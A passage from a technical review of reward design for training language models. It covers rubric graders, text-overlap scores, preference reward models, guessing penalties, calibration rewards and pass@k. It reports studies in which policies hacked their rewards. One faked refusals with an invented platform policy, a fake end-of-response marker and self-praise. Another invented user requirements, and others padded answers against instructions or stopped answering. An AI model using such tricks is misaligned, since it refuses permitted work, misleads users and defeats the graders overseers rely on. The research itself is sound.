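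| Rubric | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score | Accuracy on better answers | Accuracy on worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One very good pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four very good pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four varied, very good pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

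Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1. Ties count as wrong, which is why some figures are below 50%. The figures come from 1,000 random training prompts, which may not all have been medical. Compared with a good pair, a single very good pair improved accuracy more on the better answers and less on the worse ones, and it led to better training. This supports the theory. The last two rows fit the theory less well, since the varied pairs gave the best training results but slightly lower accuracy on the better answers.

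GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so some of the improvement could reflect its preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they rely on criteria from medical experts. In longer runs, models trained with the first-draft or single-pair rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. With the fullest rubrics, the decline began only late in training, so better grading of the top responses delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

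### When optimising a proxy keeps helping

Some grader flaws are harmless at any level of optimisation, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the eventual decline a structural guarantee for flawed graders. The simplest example is a reward that always rises with quality but has the wrong spacing. Gans proves that the best policy under a KL penalty improves on the starting model whenever reward equals quality. The same argument works for any reward that ranks all outputs correctly, because exp(reward/β) always gives more weight to the better output.

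Random errors can be harmless too. If reward is quality plus an error, then

exp(reward/β) = exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β)

When the error is independent of quality, the last factor, exp(error/β), has the same average for good and bad outputs, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Average quality then rises just as it would with a perfect grader. This holds only if that average is finite, and with heavy-tailed errors it can be infinite. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result. If quality has no upper limit and both quality and error are light-tailed and independent, weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit.

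Independence between error and quality also limits the damage from heavy tails. If a system keeps only outputs that score above some threshold, a better output can pass with a smaller error in its favour. The average quality of the outputs kept therefore can't be lower than the average before selection. If it does fall, the errors must favour bad outputs, as they do for C in Gans's example. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality. Many known faults, such as rewarding length or confidence, let a model score well without doing the task well.

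Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because that would require writing down the true goal and measuring errors against it, which nobody can do. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The argument is weaker for a narrow task in which experts can rate a sample of outputs. Gao and colleagues showed that early measurements can predict later decline, though they had a gold score for every output.

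Many training runs also stop while results are still improving. OpenAI's gene model and most of the ranking models in the earlier experiments scored higher on new cases after training than before. This is evidence that moderate training on a reasonable metric helps. But those evaluations mostly used the same kind of labels as the rewards, so they could not detect harm caused by flaws in the labels.

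## Text-overlap scores, reward models and rubric graders

A good summary or translation can be worded in many ways, so a program can't score it by looking up the correct answer, as it can with a gene's position in a list. Over the past decade, developers have scored such text in three main ways: by counting the words it shares with a human-written version, by training a model on people's preferences, and by asking a language model to apply written criteria. Training on each kind of score has revealed flaws that were hard to see when researchers used it only for evaluation.

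### Counting shared words

BLEU, a score for translations, measures what share of the output's words and short phrases also appear in a reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. CIDEr compares the phrases in an image caption with those in several human captions, and gives extra weight to phrases that are rare in captions of other images.

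ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If the reference is "The court rejected the appeal," the garbled sentence "The court the appeal rejected" scores 4/5, because four of its five words appear in the right order. "Judges turned down the challenge" means the same as the reference but scores 1/5, because only "the" matches.

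Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had two reasons to train on ROUGE anyway. Supervised training shows a model the correct preceding words, but when it writes a summary, the model continues from its own words, so its mistakes accumulate. Supervised training also treats one reference summary as the only right answer, whereas ROUGE allows some variation in wording and order.

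For each article, they sampled one summary and compared its ROUGE score with that of the summary the model would write by always choosing the most probable word. The difference played the same role as GRPO's advantage. These were the results on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

| Training | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference summaries | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
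| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but human readers found its summaries the least readable. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) notes that readers also rated such summaries low for relevance, and suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric amplifies ROUGE's faults.

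The combined version scored lower on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but its summaries were more readable. The imitation term pulled the model towards ordinary human writing, much as a KL penalty pulls a policy towards its starting model. The paper's abstract gives the score of 41.16 from the model trained on ROUGE alone next to the combined model's good human ratings, so a reader could easily assume one model achieved both. The ROUGE scores are also less impressive given that copying an article's first three sentences had scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1 in earlier work, only 0.7 below the combined model.

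Google tried the same approach with BLEU. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French, averaged over eight models. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data. Human raters saw no improvement, even in the French translations. People may not notice a gain of one BLEU point, so this is weaker evidence against the score than the unreadable summaries are.

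The systems that won a 2015 image-captioning competition outscored human captions on BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and a related score, METEOR, although people still wrote much better captions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, therefore tried a newer score, SPICE, which turns captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs. SPICE ranked human captions above machine ones and correlated strongly with human ratings. But training on it produced long captions full of repeated phrases, because the graphs don't capture how well a sentence reads.

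The researchers concluded that a score must be high for captions that people like and must not be high for captions that they don't like. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. A correlation measured on existing captions can miss such a failure because few existing systems write the strange captions that exploit the score. Output C in Gans's example went unnoticed for the same reason.

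Training on an equally weighted sum of SPICE and CIDEr worked much better, and human raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those from models trained by imitation or on the older scores. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports that CIDEr alone and the combination gave the best overall results, but it mostly used CIDEr for training because SPICE is very slow to compute.

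ROUGE correlates well with human judgement when researchers compare whole systems, averaging over many summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) tested it on individual summaries, using human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. Training requires comparing individual outputs, since each update depends on which of a few outputs to the same prompt scored higher. When the researchers used a model trained on the human ratings as the reward, people rated the new summaries significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

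### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Most reward models now learn from choices between two answers instead of ratings. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given the other answer. That factor is 0.27 if the model had given the chosen answer a 73% chance, and 0.73 if it had given it only a 27% chance.

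The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change neither these probabilities nor GRPO's advantages.

The size of a score difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which may have little to do with how much better it is. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a medical answer without an obvious spelling mistake, but only 55% prefer the answer with the correct dose, because most of them don't know what the dose should be. The fitted score differences are log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 for the spelling and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 for the dose. A policy trained on these scores would gain 23 times as much reward from fixing the spelling as from correcting the dose.

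*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this method on posts from Reddit. People compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the policy on the reward model's scores with Proximal Policy Optimization, and could repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

To compare the learned score with ROUGE, they sampled many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on each measure. As the number of samples grew, human-rated quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. Too much optimisation against the learned score also lowered quality, an effect that Gao and colleagues later measured in detail.

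### Whether a more accurate grader trains a better policy

Developers can test a reward model before using it by checking how often its scores match preferences left out of its training data. Gehrmann points out that the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, contained no evaluation of its reward model. Public benchmarks for reward models have since appeared, but a high score on one does not guarantee a good policy. Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance is one reason.

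In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the "gold" judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They trained most of the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, but they trained two with reinforcement learning alone. Finally, they used the judges to grade small policies, which they trained for up to 1,200 steps.

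| Judge used as grader | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no copying | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no copying | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
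| 8B, reasoning, copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

Krippendorff's alpha measures each judge's agreement with the gold judge, with 100 being perfect. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it got high rewards from that judge and poor scores from the gold judge. The 4B judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning had lower agreement, but the gold judge rated its policies highly. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results.

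Agreement was a better guide to policy quality among judges that differed mainly in how long they reasoned. Across three 8B judges, as the average tokens per answer rose from 43 to 200 to 982, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the gold judge's ratings of their policies generally improved too.

But those high scores did not come from good answers. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for most of the run, then jumped somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to refuse requests in a way that earned high scores from the judge. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model claimed that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented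 policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this trick, but the trick still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing each answer with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The trick worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%, and the policies built on two other models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

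A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The policy added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to attribute these requirements to the user, so it marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

The copying stage may explain why the gold judge did not detect the trick. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably picks up its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one works on the other. The judges that skipped this stage presumably had different weaknesses, so the gold judge could detect outputs that exploited them. Since GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, some weaknesses must be common to several language models. Reading the outputs exposed the problem, while the judge's agreement, the training reward, the gold score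 and the creative-writing benchmark all looked excellent.

### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

A rubric ought to leave less room for such tricks, because it replaces a general impression with specific yes-or-no questions. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied two ways rubric-based training can go wrong. The grader may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then applied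 the same rubrics to the same answers. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its grader, and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected:

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

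The share also rose by about 25 points on medical questions when the researchers trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters under GPT-4o mini, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

These percentages cover only new credits, so they could rise just because the policy had run out of real improvements. Other measures confirm that training stopped helping. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the reward on medical questions rose almost to the end, but the panel's score peaked at 0.379 at step 250 and fell to 0.360 by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. With the weak grader, the second half of the run therefore brought no improvement and lost about a fifth of the earlier gain on HealthBench, though the model still finished better than it started on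 that benchmark.

In 36% of the 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by listing two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were almost the same.

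Some of the errors that the panel found in GPT-OSS-120B's grading may have been the panel's own mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using a measure that weighs passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel members, scoring 80.2 while they scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3.

The researchers also put the rubric in the prompt, which showed how little of it the model had learned. Before any training, the panel scored the model's medical answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with GPT-4o mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Users don't supply rubrics, so putting one in the prompt can't replace training. The researchers then measured how much less probable the rubric-guided answers became when they removed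 the rubric from the prompt. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, which makes it a useful check that requires no outside judge.

A stronger grader reduced the first problem but could not fix the second. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and asked the panel to compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The same judges, rating answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, gave these averages:

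| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In a sample of 12,956 criteria from the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer but impossible to list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

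Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for content and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers four of the nine scores 0.5. A longer answer that covers six but includes a false statement scores 0.6. Even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly would score the longer answer higher, because it gains two points for content and loses only one for the false statement.

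Training changed the answers in line with these incentives. The share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more content criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims was about the same. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline in fault avoidance.

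The comparison without the rubric was not entirely neutral either, because it favoured the original model's short answers. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is reasonable for medicine. The overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points. No doctors compared the two models' answers, and each setting had only one training run.

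The stronger grader did reduce the harm. In a related comparison with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the medical model's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, ratings fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. A better grader can stop giving credit for claims the answer never made, but it can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't mention.

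Later work has tried to improve the grading, the rubric or both. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader to see when a policy starts to exploit them, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random set of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to adapt to one fixed list. This should help against criteria that are easy to satisfy superficially, but it adds no penalty for a fault that the full rubric ignores. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and *Chasing the Tail* refines rubrics by comparing very good answers.

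### OpenAI's three graders for one task

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries different graders on one task, from text matching to a detailed rubric. The task is to answer medical questions with one short phrase, such as a diagnosis or a drug. The guide trains o4-mini on 100 questions and uses 100 for testing.

The first grader compared strings. It gave 85% of the weight to a similarity score based on shared words and letters, and 15% to an exact match. The training reward stayed flat, which OpenAI attributes to a signal that wasn't rich enough. The formula's scores make this plausible:

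| Model's answer | Reference answer | String score |
|---|---|---|
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
| carotid duplex ultrasound | carotid doppler | 0.55 |
| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| acute rheumatic fever | postinfectious glomerulonephritis | 0.22 |

The second row contains two names for nearly the same test, while the answer in the third row confuses a hormone deficiency with a tumour. Their scores differ by only 0.07, so the reward did little to train the model towards the better medical answer.

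OpenAI then used GPT-4.1 as the grader, with a rubric that added points for each rule an answer satisfied: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same family of disease and 0.15 for sharing part of a term. Scores sometimes jumped by 20 to 30 percentage points without the answers becoming more accurate, because the model had started to pad them with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the reference answer was "aspirin", for example, the model gave a dose of chewable aspirin and added nitroglycerin.

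The prompt required a response of exactly one phrase. But the grader received only the reference and the answer, and none of its rules penalised extra text. Padding gave an answer more chances to satisfy a rule, so the reward favoured ignoring the instruction.

The third grader, also GPT-4.1, placed each answer on one of six levels of clinical similarity, from the same concept to unrelated. The level made up 90% of the score and spelling similarity made up 10%, with a small penalty for leaving out an important word such as "acute". OpenAI used the padded answers from the previous run to help design this grader. After training with it, the model averaged 0.719 on the test questions over three runs, compared with 0.667 for the original o4-mini and 0.678 for o3.

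The same grader supplied the reward and measured the gain of about five points, so some of that gain may come from the model learning to exploit the grader's errors. The guide also presents a list of remaining mistakes and a histogram of scores as results from the third grader, but the scores in the list fit the old string formula. For example, "Carotid duplex ultrasound" gets 0.5525, which is 0.85 times a similarity of 0.65, whereas the third grader rounds to three decimal places. The histogram appears to use the same string scores. Its top band, which only exact matches can reach under that formula, contains 24 of the original model's answers and 20 of the fine-tuned model's. The improvement therefore depends on the third grader correctly scoring answers worded differently from the reference.

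It may well have been right, since clinical terms have many synonyms. But OpenAI checked the grader with o3 instead of a doctor, and says a real application would need expert review. Some padding returned despite the new rules, and the fine-tuned model used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, up from 424. On some questions, both the fine-tuned model and o3 scored zero, which OpenAI sees as a sign that the reference answers may be wrong. It recommends having an expert relabel those questions before spending more on training.

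## Right-or-wrong rewards: guessing, abstaining and repeated attempts

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the grader can return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Even if this check is always accurate, it doesn't settle what the model should do when unsure, or whether it should solve a few problems every time or many problems some of the time.

### When a guess costs nothing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

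A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but by their formula a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.) The table shows the expected score for answering:

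| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

The penalty also changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose that for a hard question, a group of 16 outputs contains one lucky guess, seven wrong guesses and eight admissions of ignorance:

| Output | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
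|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +3.87 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | −0.26 | +0.80 |
| Wrong answer | −0.26 | −1.12 |

Without a penalty, the update discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer.

However, GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards can override the chosen threshold, just as it can override the spacing of ranking scores. If 15 outputs abstain and one answers, training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a threshold of 90%. Leaving out the division restores the intended threshold.

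Kalai and colleagues use the scoring argument to explain why models still *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods. Some errors come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know".

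They therefore want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the threshold in each question, as some school exams do. If the threshold is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on the penalty. If the question states it, one model can adjust to every threshold, and researchers can check whether it does.

The proof shows which response scores best, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the scoring. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that training on human preferences has reduced some hallucinations. Their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") also leave out partial uncertainty and don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

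Recent models tend to sound sure when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. A hedge was a weak warning sign, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers. These results fit the argument about incentives, but they don't show whether the scoring caused the behaviour.

OpenAI advises making guesses less likely to succeed by replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones or dividing broad categories into narrower ones. Even then, "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

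### Rewarding honest confidence

Another option is to have the model state how confident it is and include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to

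p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right, q = p. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore has no reason to misreport its confidence or choose a worse answer. It also never has to abstain, because a user can apply any threshold to the stated confidence.

The squared error is a proper scoring rule, like the one for forecasts, but not every proper rule works here. If the reward instead used the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule must be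 bounded to prevent this.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
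|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions. Prompting that model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. Training a separate model to predict which answers were right came closer to RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, but it requires running a second large model. RLCR's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

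Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLCR sacrifices accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 40.0% after ordinary GRPO and 32.8% after RLCR, a gap of about two problems on a 30-problem exam. Across five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 57.4% and RLCR 56.5%, though RLCR did better on three of the five. That GRPO model also had to state its confidence. GRPO averaged 60.4% without that requirement, so most of the loss may come from asking the model to state its confidence.

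Ma and colleagues also prove that the two goals conflict while a model is overconfident. They assume that more confident outputs are more often right, so an update that makes confident outputs rarer also makes right answers rarer. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible policy, not the updates that lead to it. To address the conflict, Ma and colleagues apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Their method averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR.

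Confidence scores can also be useless even when calibration error is low. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its scores don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell during RLCR training, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

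They trace this to the starting model. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and training can reinforce only the values that the model produces. They therefore fine-tuned the model first on examples covering the whole range of confidence, which improved all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. However, RLCR did improve the separation between right and wrong answers in Ma and colleagues' tests, which also used Qwen3-8B.

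The algorithm also matters. *EmoCaliber* (2025) used RLCR's confidence reward with standard GRPO to train a model that identifies emotions in images, and most of the model's stated confidences were above 90%. Removing GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards and switching to a logarithmic reward largely fixed this.

### Silence that has nothing to do with doubt

Penalties for wrong answers can train a model to stop answering altogether. A model that is right 60% of the time and faces a threshold of 90% scores best by abstaining on most questions. If it starts to abstain on all of them, every output in every group scores 0, and the rewards no longer push it back towards answering.

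A model can also stop answering because the reward doesn't depend on whether it answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on the response's length and how many citations and legal terms it contained. They also recorded a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but did not use it in training.

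The training reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because only 10.9% of responses gave an answer in the required form, down from 90.0%.

Much of this is explained by the setup. The model was prompted to put its answer at the end, and responses could not exceed 256 tokens. The length reward increased with response length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably reached the limit before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer, but that testing the model with a higher limit would do so. They also prove that never answering is an optimal policy for such a reward if leaving out the answer doesn't change the other features. The experiment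 used one model and one training run.

The true reward gave little sign that the model had almost stopped answering. Calculated from the published rates, it fell only from about 0.10 on the test questions before training (50% right minus 40% wrong) to 0.035 afterwards. The drop was small because the original model's answers scored little better than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and the original model was right on just 55.6% of the questions it answered. The share of questions answered showed the problem much more clearly.

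Adding a reward for correctness would help only if it were large enough. The bare response "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the training reward, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a correct answer would have to add more than 2 points for a short, correct response to compete with a long one that never reaches an answer. They also suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit.

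### One attempt or many

So far, the model has had one chance at each question. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k separate attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a question with one right answer, giving credit when any of k attempts is right resembles recall@k, which gives full credit if the answer is anywhere in the first k places of a list. But separate attempts may all make the same mistake, whereas a model writing a single list has the earlier items in its context and can avoid repeating them.

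Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, while model B solves each problem half the time. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.5. Model A's average pass@2 is still 0.5, but model B's is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. With ten attempts, model B scores 0.999.

The second model is more useful if something, such as a proof checker, can identify the right attempt. Someone who has to accept the first answer gains nothing from the model's variety. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward is an average of pass@1, so it gives the two models the same score.

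### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

Training for pass@1 can reduce pass@k if it makes a model rely on fewer approaches. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, one that solves three of four problems and another that solves only the fourth.

| Use of the first strategy | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.913 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, pass@1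 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

The starting model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could solve. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more common. More varied sampling closed only part of the gap, and a small KL penalty greatly lowered pass@128 without improving pass@1. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

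With so many attempts, a model could reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The starting model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of the six AIME problems that the researchers could judge clearly. Lucky guesses therefore explain only a small part of its success on these problems.

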